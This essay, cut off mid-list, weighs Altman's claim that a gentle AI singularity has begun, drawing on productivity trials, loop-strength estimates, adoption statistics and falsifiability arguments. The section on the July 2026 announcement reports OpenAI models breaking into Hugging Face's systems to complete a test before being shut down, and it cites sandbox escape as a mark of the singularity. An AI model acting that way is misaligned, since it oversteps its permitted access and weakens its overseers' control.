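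The blog's author gave the question to o3-pro, an OpenAI model, and passed on its reasons why wages might hardly move. Contracts and institutional pay scales change slowly, employers keep part of the gain, and scientists may spend the time they save on other things. The model's estimate was that pay might rise by perhaps 10%, years after the change in output. Higher output per scientist can also push wages down, because a laboratory with a fixed amount of work then needs fewer scientists. Hanson's question is a good reason to doubt a large gain that lasts for many years, but it could not show whether a large gain had happened by June 2025.

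Pay did jump for a few people. Altman said Meta was offering top AI researchers signing bonuses of $100 million, Kahn reported that same month. Companies competing for scarce experts might pay that much whether or not AI had made those experts more productive.

Controlled trials give better evidence. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, describes the best-known one, which took place just before Altman's essay. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

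METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported different results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR decided to redesign the experiment for that reason.

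Neither trial directly refutes Altman, because both tested programmers rather than scientists in general, and experts working on familiar code may have had the least to gain. But Altman's evidence also consisted of self-reports, and participants in the first trial, which tested the tools of early 2025, sincerely reported a speed-up when they had slowed down.

Later surveys deserve the same caution. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that technical workers surveyed by METR put their gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about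 1.5, and correcting for an error of that size would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether people still overestimate their speed by that much, but a gain of two or three times is much more plausible for Anthropic's staff in 2026 than for scientists in general in 2025.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI can make researchers much faster without starting a process that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone is enough to keep speeding up progress, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In their model this depends on three quantities multiplied together:

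returns to research × research gain per point of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The returns to research are the parameter *r* in the growth models. Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources that go into research have both been tripling each year. To estimate how much efficiency gains improve capabilities, they use Epoch's data, which imply that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 6.5 in the model's units. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

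Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents is 9% per point. Multiplied by 6.5, this gives a loop strength of about 0.6, well short of 1. By the arithmetic of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a loop with a constant strength of 0.6 would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as human effort alone, but would still die away if that effort stopped. Altman's word "larval" fits a loop this weak, but it also implies that the loop will mature, which would require it to get stronger.

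The loop may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result also depends heavily on the estimate they use for algorithmic efficiency, which has it tripling each year. Another estimate in their survey of the evidence has it growing tenfold. If that one is correct and everything else stays the same, *r* is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop is already strong enough to sustain its own acceleration.

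Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At 15 points a year, it implies that AI makes research nearly four times as productive within a year. That is about what Anthropic's staff reported, and it is probably too high. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing power that runs coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If research resources are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same progress implies a lower *r* and a higher threshold.

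Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI helps most with work that a computer can check, such as speeding up a routine, and less with designing new kinds of model. Once the easy parts are fast, the slow parts take up nearly all the time. At Google, for example, a 23% gain in one routine cut training time by 1%. Some of the easy parts also can't get much faster. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

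They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The laboratories would then see something like an intelligence explosion in their own measurements, while the wider economy changed little.

The laboratories could narrow these possibilities by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much any laboratory spends running AI for its own research. They would also like a randomised trial that measures how much more researchers get done when they switch to a more capable model. This gain is the weakest number in the calculation, and only the laboratories have the models and staff to measure it at the frontier.

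## Why daily life still feels normal

If only AI research accelerated, most people's daily lives would change little. Altman described such a world in June 2025, when he wrote that life was "much less weird" than it should have been with superintelligence so close. This normality could be the early part of a fast takeoff, but it has at least five possible explanations, which predict different things.

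### Five explanations

In Altman's account, a great deal has already changed, but daily life still feels normal because people have become used to the changes and stopped remarking on them. He writes that "after some initial shock" most people are "pretty used to" AI, and that people can adapt "to almost anything".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that less has changed than AI would allow, because institutions adopt it slowly. They made the case in a 2025 essay that compares AI to electricity, and restated it that September in a guide to AI as Normal Technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four steps they describe: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and organisations, laws and norms adapt. Every step takes time, and the last can take decades. Air traffic control still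 depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are plain.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve quickly, and even if it improves itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI. They were puzzled when people disappointed by GPT-5 began agreeing with them, since one disappointing model doesn't affect their argument.

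thezvi, the blog of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, offers two more explanations. The first is that people don't know what the tools can do. Mowshowitz denies that anyone is used to AI, and admits that he had not found time to work out what o3-pro could do for him. People find a few easy uses, take them for granted and get on with their day. He notes that even scams, spam and deepfakes were rarer than the technology would have allowed. That is a telling example, because a swindler needs no approval from a legal department, so slow institutions cannot explain the shortfall.

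His second explanation is that being close to superintelligence does not change the world, and that "what makes the world look weird is actually building it."

The simplest explanation, which the essayist Freddie deBoer gives in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, is that nothing transformative is happening. He thinks the great transformation happened between about 1870 and 1970. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 today. Households spent half their budget on food in 1870 and 15% in 1970. He writes that someone carried from 1926 to 1976 would hardly recognise the world, while someone carried from 1976 to 2026 would soon find their way around. Language models produce more text, images and code, which people already had in excess, whereas cheaper energy and more housing require work on physical things.

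DeBoer also makes a base-rate argument, which Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* disputes. If humanity lasts at least 300,000 years and a life lasts at most 100, any given life has about a one in 3,000 chance of including a singular event. But such events are not equally likely in every year. Someone who applied this rule in 1900 would have dismissed the century that deBoer himself considers extraordinary.

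| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| People get used to AI (Altman) | Large measurable changes that people no longer remark on |
| Institutions adopt slowly (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Access spreads fast and output rises slowly, however good the models are; 2027 looks much like 2025 |
| Few people know what the tools can do (Mowshowitz) | Skilled users pull far ahead of everyone else, and effects grow as people learn, even without better models |
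| The large effects need superintelligence (Mowshowitz) | Little change at first, then a sudden break |
| Nothing transformative is happening (deBoer) | Growth stays near 2% a year and physical life stays the same, however many people use AI |

### Many users, few hours

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, about one person in seven, and over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's earlier figures as 250 million weekly users in October 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. The number more than tripled in that year and grew by about half in the next 14 months. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reported that the service was nearing one billion weekly users seven months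 later than OpenAI had projected.

These numbers are enormous, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A weekly user might hand over a day's work or ask for one recipe. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Before then, people could use the reasoning models by picking them from a menu, which required no new law or reorganisation. The episode fits Mowshowitz's explanation better than one based on slow institutions, although Narayanan and Kapoor also count users' learning curves among the things that slow adoption.

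*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, reports that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it is used in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that AI makes people about a quarter more productive during the hours they use it, so the total gain is small mainly because they use it for so few hours.

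Those figures predate the agents of 2026, which could change them. According to Mediasat, OpenAI added agents called dots to its $20-a-month plan in December. A dot watches its user's email and calendar, flags things the user may have missed and carries out tasks on the web without waiting for a prompt, so the user does not have to know what to ask for. Tools like this should increase AI's effects within a year or two if ignorance is the main obstacle, but they will help much less if the obstacle is organisations.

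Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both from August 2026, draw on a US Census Bureau question about whether firms use AI. The share of firms that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about 2031. A firm that occasionally drafts a letter with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganized around AI agents, so the share of firms that have changed how they work is probably much smaller.

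### Output per hour and first jobs

If AI were transforming the economy, output per hour of work should eventually rise faster. In the third quarter of 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in US nonfarm businesses, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives a lower figure for the whole year. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. If the extra 0.7 of a point lasted for ten years, output per hour would end up about 7% higher than otherwise, which would be very welcome but far short of a singularity.

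AI cannot explain all of the improvement, because nearly three of those years came before ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City that found the recent gains were "not yet broad-based" and came mostly from a small group of industries. The St. Louis Fed had earlier estimated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. That is modest, as Fortune says, but total productivity growth over 2023 and 2024 was only about 4%, so AI supplied more than a quarter of it if the estimate is right.

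The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson has a bet on these numbers with Robert Gordon, whose history of American growth is deBoer's main authority. According to The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. On the current figures, he would still win if growth dropped to about 1% for the rest of the decade, so the bet is a poor test of whether AI is transforming anything. Brynjolfsson himself cautioned in the Financial Times that confirming a new trend would take "several more periods of sustained growth".

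Evidence from the job market is more striking, but economists dispute it. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But an article reposted by the technology site Slashdot reports employment growth in graduate roles in fields such as computer systems, accounting and market research. It also reports that, since ChatGPT's release, sectors in which more than 10% of firms use AI have hired about as many recent graduates as sectors in which fewer do. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July that AI "hasn't displaced workers" so far.

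These findings can all be true. If a bank hires fewer young programmers and more young salespeople, a gap can open between the occupations even if the bank hires as many graduates as before. A dividing line at 10% of firms is also too low to isolate the heavy users. But the 19% gap might have causes other than AI, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back when interest rates rose. If AI did cause it, daily life already feels abnormal to some people in their early twenties, but they are too few to move the national averages.

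### What the figures can tell apart

Habit is the weakest general explanation because it can make people less surprised by AI but cannot keep output per hour from rising. If AI had already transformed the economy, economists could measure the change even if people were no longer impressed. Altman's best answer would be that output figures miss much of AI's benefit because most ChatGPT users pay nothing for it. Free advice from a chatbot may matter a lot to the person who gets it. But people have mainly got used to a very good chatbot, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to the larger changes he forecasts.

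Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI feels less dramatic than it is. They think its spread feels overwhelming but is slower than it seems. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get ready because computers were expensive and connections were slow, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once. People therefore keep having to decide whether to use new features, and they usually decide not to.

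Slow institutions and unskilled users could each explain why AI use is wide but shallow, and both probably contribute. National statistics can't separate their effects. Comparing employees with self-employed people would work better, because the self-employed face the same learning curve but have no organisation to change.

The Long Boring and the wait for superintelligence are harder still to separate, because both predict ordinary growth for now. DeBoer would test them by watching the growth rate, which has stayed at about 2% a year. He writes, "wake me up when that changes." But this test would have missed the inventions he most admires. Conversable Economist (2026) notes that electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet do not seem to have changed the long-run growth rate of the American economy. Such inventions may have kept growth going when it would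 otherwise have faded, in which case a steady 2% is compatible with a great deal of change.

His distinction between bits and atoms offers a more precise test, and the evidence so far supports him. American manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3% in the quarter when productivity across all business rose at 3.6%. One quarter is weak evidence, but a lasting improvement in factories, building or medicine would count against him well before economy-wide growth did.

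In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict a slow start and Mowshowitz also predicts one before superintelligence. They disagree about what happens afterwards, and the data provide no evidence about that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

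### The Industrial Revolution as a test case

Altman cites how jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution as a sign that people will "assimilate new tools quickly". The comparison helps him in one respect, because the early Industrial Revolution barely showed in people's incomes. According to Strange Loop Canon, a blog that reviewed the economic historian Brad DeLong's *Slouching Towards Utopia*, the welfare of a typical person in the global North scarcely doubled in the 120 years after 1750. Population growth absorbed most of the gains from the steam engine. Doubling in 120 years means growth of about 0.6% a year, or 6% in a decade and 26% over a working life of forty years. Growth was even slower in the first decades, when one bad harvest could wipe out several years of gains.

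During the Industrial Revolution, people noticed the new machines long before they noticed any benefit. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, quoted in DeLong's slides for *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), doubted in the mid-nineteenth century that the mechanical inventions made so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He thought they had let a larger population live "the same life of drudgery and imprisonment". The term "Industrial Revolution" became common in English only after the historian Arnold Toynbee lectured on it in the early 1880s, more than a century after James Watt's steam engine.

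Scholars still disagree about when the break came. DeLong's book puts it at around 1870, when globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation appeared together. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, “The Singularity Is in Our Past”*, DeLong takes up the statistician Cosma Shalizi's idea that industrialisation was the singularity. If historians with all the records can differ by a century over the date, the people living through the break could hardly have dated it.

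So most people can live through an immense change without noticing it. But the averages hide much suffering. The change was obvious to the handloom weavers who lost their livelihoods to power looms, and to the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Mill's complaint also shows that a change can feel ordinary because its benefits have not arrived, which is not what Altman means by gentle.

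None of this shows that a much faster change would go unnoticed. Altman imagines a decade of research done in a year, or in a month, which would be ten or 120 times the normal pace. At those speeds, the 120 years after 1750 would have taken twelve years or one year. This comparison is only a rough guide, because living standards do not rise in step with research.

A doubling in about twelve years might well be manageable. China's income per head doubled faster than that for three decades after 1980, and most people coped, although the change was obvious to everyone. But China was mainly adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and its people could see roughly what was coming by looking at other countries. No country has ever gone through a doubling in one year.

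### Can people adapt fast enough?

Whether a singularity could be barely felt depends on keeping apart the level of technology, the rate at which it changes and the experience of living with it. Suppose that people are used to technology as it stood some years ago, and call this delay their adaptation time. Then

doublings people have yet to get used to = adaptation time / doubling time

If people take two years to adapt and technology doubles in capability every year, the newest systems are always four times as capable as the ones people are used to. Because that ratio stays constant, life could feel much the same for as long as the exponential growth lasts. This is the best argument for Altman's phrase "impressive but manageable". It shows that a barely felt singularity is a coherent idea, since technology could reach any level without anyone feeling rushed.

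The argument fails if capability doubles faster. With ten doublings a year and the same two-year delay, people would be twenty doublings behind, and the newest systems would be about a million times as capable as the ones people were used to. Altman raises the possibility of a much faster pace but does not ask whether people could keep up with it.

Suppose, for example, that a worker needs two years to retrain each time technology makes their occupation obsolete, and that the second disruption comes ten years after the first. Each later interval is 71% as long as the one before it, the same ratio as for doublings of software efficiency when *r* is 2.

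| Disruption | Year it happens | Years until the next | Years of work after retraining | Share of the interval in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Second | 10 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 72% |
| Third | 17 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Fourth | 22 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Fifth | 26 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Sixth | 28 | 1.8 | None | 0% |

For the first 17 years, the worker is employed about three-quarters of the time and could reasonably call the change manageable. Eleven years later, each new occupation disappears before the worker has finished training for it. If the interval had stayed at ten years, retraining would have kept working indefinitely. The outcome depends on whether the intervals shrink, and the first two or three give little warning.

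Retraining might also get faster, perhaps with the help of AI tutors. If the time needed fell by 29% after each disruption, the worker would stay at 80% throughout, but by the sixth disruption retraining would have to take about four months. That may be enough to learn new software, but training in nursing or law depends on practice, examinations and other people's time. Alternatively, AI could do the adapting. People need to learn less to use a program that understands plain speech than one with a manual, and patients need to learn almost nothing to benefit from a better drug.

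Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that there may be nothing to retrain for. In chess, people working with computers could beat computers alone for a while, until the people stopped adding anything. If AI can also do each new job better, a shorter retraining course does not help. He adds that people cannot adapt to some changes at any speed, such as losing the resources they need to live. Altman expects some work to survive because people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and not about machines. He also counts on new policies that a richer society could afford. Both replies have some force, but the second relies on governments to share the wealth, so life would be manageable because of politics rather than human adaptability.

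People also feel only the changes that reach them. Altman imagines that researchers might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. Most people could live through both without changing their routines. Institutions can also shield people from sudden change. In a conversation posted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says that factories at first gained little from electricity. Owners had to reorganise their factories before they saw much benefit, and workers had years to get used to the result. Hospitals, courts and employers might adopt superintelligence just as slowly.

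The same delay would also hold back the benefits Altman promises. A cure that takes fifteen years to reach patients disturbs nobody's routine, but people die waiting for it. If it reaches them in months, along with hundreds of other cures, then hospitals, insurers and pension funds have to change in months as well. Altman gives no reason to expect a transformation of everyday life that is both fast and barely felt.

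DeBoer asks whether the singularity can be "all that it's cracked up to be" if most people didn't notice it. The answer depends on what the word means. If it means the point at which machines start to improve themselves, that could happen inside a few data centres without anyone outside noticing. Von Neumann, though, meant a point after which human affairs could not go on as people know them, so by his definition the singularity has not happened if people's affairs are going on as before.

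## Can the thesis be proved wrong?

DeBoer takes uneventful daily life as evidence that no singularity has happened, while Altman takes it as a sign of how a singularity feels from inside. People also cite dramatic events, such as an AI breaking into another company's systems, as evidence that the singularity has begun. If both kinds of evidence support the thesis, nothing can count against it, and Altman names no observation that would. Quiroz-Gutierrez makes nearly the same criticism. He writes that because Altman has the transformation begin while people are in control and life seems normal, each new AI capability "could be treated as another sign" that it has arrived.

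The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He also held that a theory gains support only from predictions that might have failed.

Probability theory gives a similar result. An observation changes the odds on a claim by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

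An ordinary week in 2025 was very likely whether or not a gentle singularity had begun. The two probabilities are about equal, so seeing such a week barely changes the odds that the thesis is true. Calm and upheaval also can't both raise those odds. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 50% chance, expects calm with 80% probability and would move to 55% on seeing it. They must then fall to 30% on seeing upheaval, because the two results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 50%.

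People can find confirmation of the singularity in familiar technology. Katherine Dee argued in one piece that the singularity had already been accomplished, and mentioned that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D renderings of her unborn children. DeBoer replied that doctors gave the first fetal ultrasounds in the 1950s.

The charge is too strong as it stands, though, because Altman expects fast progress in the laboratories and tolerable change everywhere else, which is one of four possible combinations.

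| | Daily life stays manageable | Daily life is in upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress speeds up | The thesis holds | A takeoff, but not a gentle one |
| AI progress fades | No takeoff | Neither a takeoff nor gentle |

Three of the four outcomes would refute Altman, so the thesis does rule something out. But he leaves room to deny that any of the three has happened. He allows for whole classes of jobs disappearing and writes that "some things will go really wrong", so he could deny that a bad year amounted to upheaval. He gives the takeoff no minimum speed, so he could also deny that a slow year meant it was fading. To prevent this, he would have to specify how bad a year must be to count as upheaval and how slow it must be to count as fading.

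### The announcement of July 2026

Altman's boldest restatement of the thesis came in *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026), a 70-minute podcast interview on how to start a company, published by Relentless on 25 July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said. "This is the moment." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about the singularity at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and he expected the outcome to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported that he also called the visions of some rival companies, which he did not name, "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. According to *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity* (2026), in the investor newsletter The VC Corner, he worried less about rogue machines than about a few firms deciding to run the technology for everyone else.

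The remark made news because of its timing. Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* that OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face days earlier. The company said its models had gone there because the site might hold models and data that would help them complete the test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the break-in. But Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, had spoken in May only of the "foothills of the singularity", a phrase Marcus considers safer. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed such talk as "made up", according to The Week.

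In the remarks these outlets quote, Altman never offers the break-in as evidence. Musk made that connection, and Quiroz-Gutierrez thought it easy to see why Altman "might have a point". So the part of the charge about calm applies to Altman himself, who wrote that wonders becoming routine is how the singularity goes, while the part about drama applies mostly to other people. An early example came nine days after the essay appeared, when *Fortune* (2025) wrote that new research "suggests he may be right".

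In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to concentrate on the future of AGI, while Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Axios called the changes "the clearest institutional evidence yet" that the builders of AI see something extraordinary coming. They are good evidence of what the builders believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right, because investors and engineers have also moved together towards technologies that failed.

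Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve an AI escaping its sandbox, people losing control of it, and the AI setting its own goals and being able to sustain itself. The models at Hugging Face did escape, but they were still pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down, so even this dramatic event did not meet all of his conditions. Jackson's conditions are open to dispute, and he stated them only after the event. But anyone can apply them to future incidents, most of which will not meet them.

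Another remark Altman made in the interview is hard to reconcile with the essay. He said that AI had advanced along an exponential with no single tipping point, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*. But he added that AI was in another of its "decisive periods", as it had been when OpenAI began, and that the curve could still go one of two ways. If so, AI has not crossed an event horizon in the sense of a point of no return, and nobody can be sure that the curve will stay smooth. The remark does give the thesis more content, since one of the two ways must be the wrong one. If Altman described what would happen on the wrong one, he would be naming the kind of observation his critics ask for.

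Altman has also announced a beginning several times. The Nation (2026) quotes him as saying in 2016 that "the merge has begun". In January 2025 he wrote in a six-word story that humanity was near the singularity, but that it was unclear on which side. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started, and in July 2026 he said humanity was in the singularity. These could be successive stages of one process, but without a description of each stage, nobody can tell whether the latest came early or late, or whether it happened at all.

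### A word without a definition

Marcus complains that Altman's 2025 essay on the singularity "never defines the term". He says the same of the other executives who claim the singularity is here, and adds that, as far as he knows, only he has asked them what they mean. He is right about the essay. Altman writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that wonders become routine, which describes how it unfolds and feels but doesn't define it.

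Marcus therefore tries other people's definitions. He finds that people can still switch AI off, so technology has not escaped human control. Nobody has merged with AI through a brain implant in the way Kurzweil imagines. The age of abundance that Musk promises has not come, and Marcus doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee. He says it is "laughable" to think that Good's machine, which would far surpass every human intellect, exists. He also cites what he calls the Klarna effect, in which employers boast that AI lets them cut staff and then quietly hire people again, and a Wall Street Journal report that large employers were planning to add workers, some because of AI's costs and limitations.

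Marcus's survey of definitions is fair, and it shows that the singularity has not arrived in five senses of the word. But it leaves out the definition that suits Altman best, Axios's moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. On a loose reading, AI that helps researchers build better AI already meets that definition, and rehiring at ordinary companies has little bearing on it. Altman can therefore answer Marcus by saying that this is the definition he meant.

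Defining the singularity as "the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence" would not make Altman's thesis testable. Riemer and Peter argue that the question of whether humans or AI are more intelligent "does not compute", because there is "no single ladder" for both to climb. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If Riemer and Peter are right, there is no such moment. A testable definition would have to name particular tasks or a particular rate of change.

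A related charge is that Altman has changed the meaning of "singularity". It applies to his essay an argument from *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems* (2026), an article in The Atlantic in which Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel trace the turmoil around AI to human incentives, capital and competition, and conclude, "It's not God in the machine; it's us." Good and Vinge expected machines to take over the design of machines, whereas Altman describes a loop in which people use AI to do research, investors pay for data centres and the data centres run better AI.

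A loop of that kind is much easier to find. Nineteenth-century railway companies used their revenue to lay more track, which brought in more revenue, and they used trains to carry the rails. If any industry that reinvests and uses its own products is in a singularity, the word no longer marks a break in history. Philosophers call one version of this problem a motte-and-bailey, in which a person makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the ambitious one once the challenge has passed. Here the modest claim is that AI helps people develop AI, and the ambitious one is that humanity has passed a point of no return on the way to superintelligence.

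Altman has a decent answer, at least for 2025. Authors may give old words new meanings if they are open about it, and he was fairly open. By calling the process larval, he claimed only an early stage of what Good described, which implies that the full process had not yet arrived. The quoted remarks of July 2026 put humanity "in the singularity" without that qualification, although people were still directing the research.

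### Turning points dated afterwards

The best general defence of the thesis is that people often recognise turning points late. The National Bureau of Economic Research committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A takeoff could likewise be under way before anyone can demonstrate it, just as no local measurement can detect a black hole's event horizon.

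Dating an event late is sound if the criteria were set beforehand. The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It also says which statistics it looks at, including employment, real income and industrial production, so a slump can fail to qualify. The committee has some discretion, and it counted the collapse of early 2020 as a recession although it lasted only two months, citing how deep and widespread the fall was. But because the rule about length was public, anyone can see that the committee stretched it.

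The comparison helps Altman less than it first appears, because the committee usually waits many months to be sure, whereas he announced the takeoff when, by his own account, it was only beginning. If only hindsight can date a takeoff, as a defender might say, that was a reason to withhold judgement in June 2025, as Altman's January remark about "the impossibility of knowing" had suggested. The committee's members also don't profit from declaring a recession, but Altman runs a company whose value depends partly on whether people believe that superintelligence is near.

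### The forecasts that can fail

Altman does make some statements that events could contradict. The table takes five of them.

| Statement in the essay | What would count as failure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 "will likely" bring systems that reach novel insights | No new result from AI that experts accept | Probably met, largely on the laboratories' own accounts |
| 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world | No general-purpose robots in paid work by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
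| Technological progress "will keep accelerating" | A steady or falling rate on a measure chosen beforehand | Steady on Epoch's index since 2024 |
| The cost of intelligence "should eventually" approach that of electricity | Automated data-centre building, but prices far above the cost of power | Untested: people still build the data centres |
| Living through it will "probably" feel manageable | Lasting mass unemployment or similar disruption | Holding, before the largest changes |

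The forecast for 2026 has held up best. OpenAI announced in September that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* cites this as one reason to ask whether the point of no return is near. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, while working with Claude. His claim was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported it.

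Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Its rules require publication and then two years in which the mathematical community generally accepts the proof, so neither claim could qualify for the prize before late 2028. Producing "novel insights" is a far lower standard than solving a prize problem, and AI would probably meet it even if both proofs failed.

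Altman set himself a harder test in the Die Welt interview that Fortune reported, where his mark of superintelligence was making discoveries that people cannot make on their own. The test has a rough date, but it is hard to show that people could not have made a discovery themselves. Even if a theorem has resisted them for a century, they might have proved it in the next. Alpöge's proof, if it holds, would not settle the question either, because he worked on it himself.

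The forecast about robots is too loose to fail as written. Industrial robots have welded car bodies since the 1960s, and that is a task in the real world, so the failure condition in the table needs the word "general-purpose". The forecast is also hard to score, because Altman's "may" could mean a 20% chance or a 60% chance. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the robots fail to arrive, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 60% forecast scores 0.36.

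The claim about cost has no date, but Altman's own figures make it measurable. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an average query (0.34 watt-hours) costs about 0.0034 cents. Someone on the $20 monthly plan who sends 100 queries a day uses about ten cents' worth of electricity a month and pays about 200 times that. Most of the difference goes on things such as chips, staff and training the next model. If "near the cost of electricity" means within a factor of two, the price for that user would have to drop to about 20 cents a month. Agent tasks use much more electricity than a query, so the ratio of price to electricity cost would be a better measure than the price alone.

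Altman may have supplied a counterexample to his own claim that humanity will adapt. According to a paraphrase in The VC Corner, a newsletter for investors, he expects most jobs to adapt better than people fear, except in mathematics, where AI's ability arrived faster than the field could absorb it. The account is second-hand, and one small profession hardly refutes a claim about humanity. Still, AI has moved fastest in mathematics, so it is the best available preview of what happens in other fields if AI progress speeds up there.

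However, these forecasts can fail even if the thesis is true. Robots might not arrive until 2030 even if the takeoff started in 2025. The forecasts could also all come true if AI is a powerful but normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Altman attaches the dates to his central claim without deriving them from it, so checking them is only a weak test of the claim.

### Conditions to fix in advance

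"The takeoff has started" would be testable if it meant that AI has begun to speed up AI progress, and if its supporters agreed beforehand on how to tell. Meeting four conditions would make the claim largely testable.

1. The rate of progress doubles for at least a year on a measure chosen beforehand. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year, that means 30 points in twelve months.
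2. Research staff and computing power grow no faster during that year than they did before.
3. Two successive generations of models each take less human work to build than the generation before.
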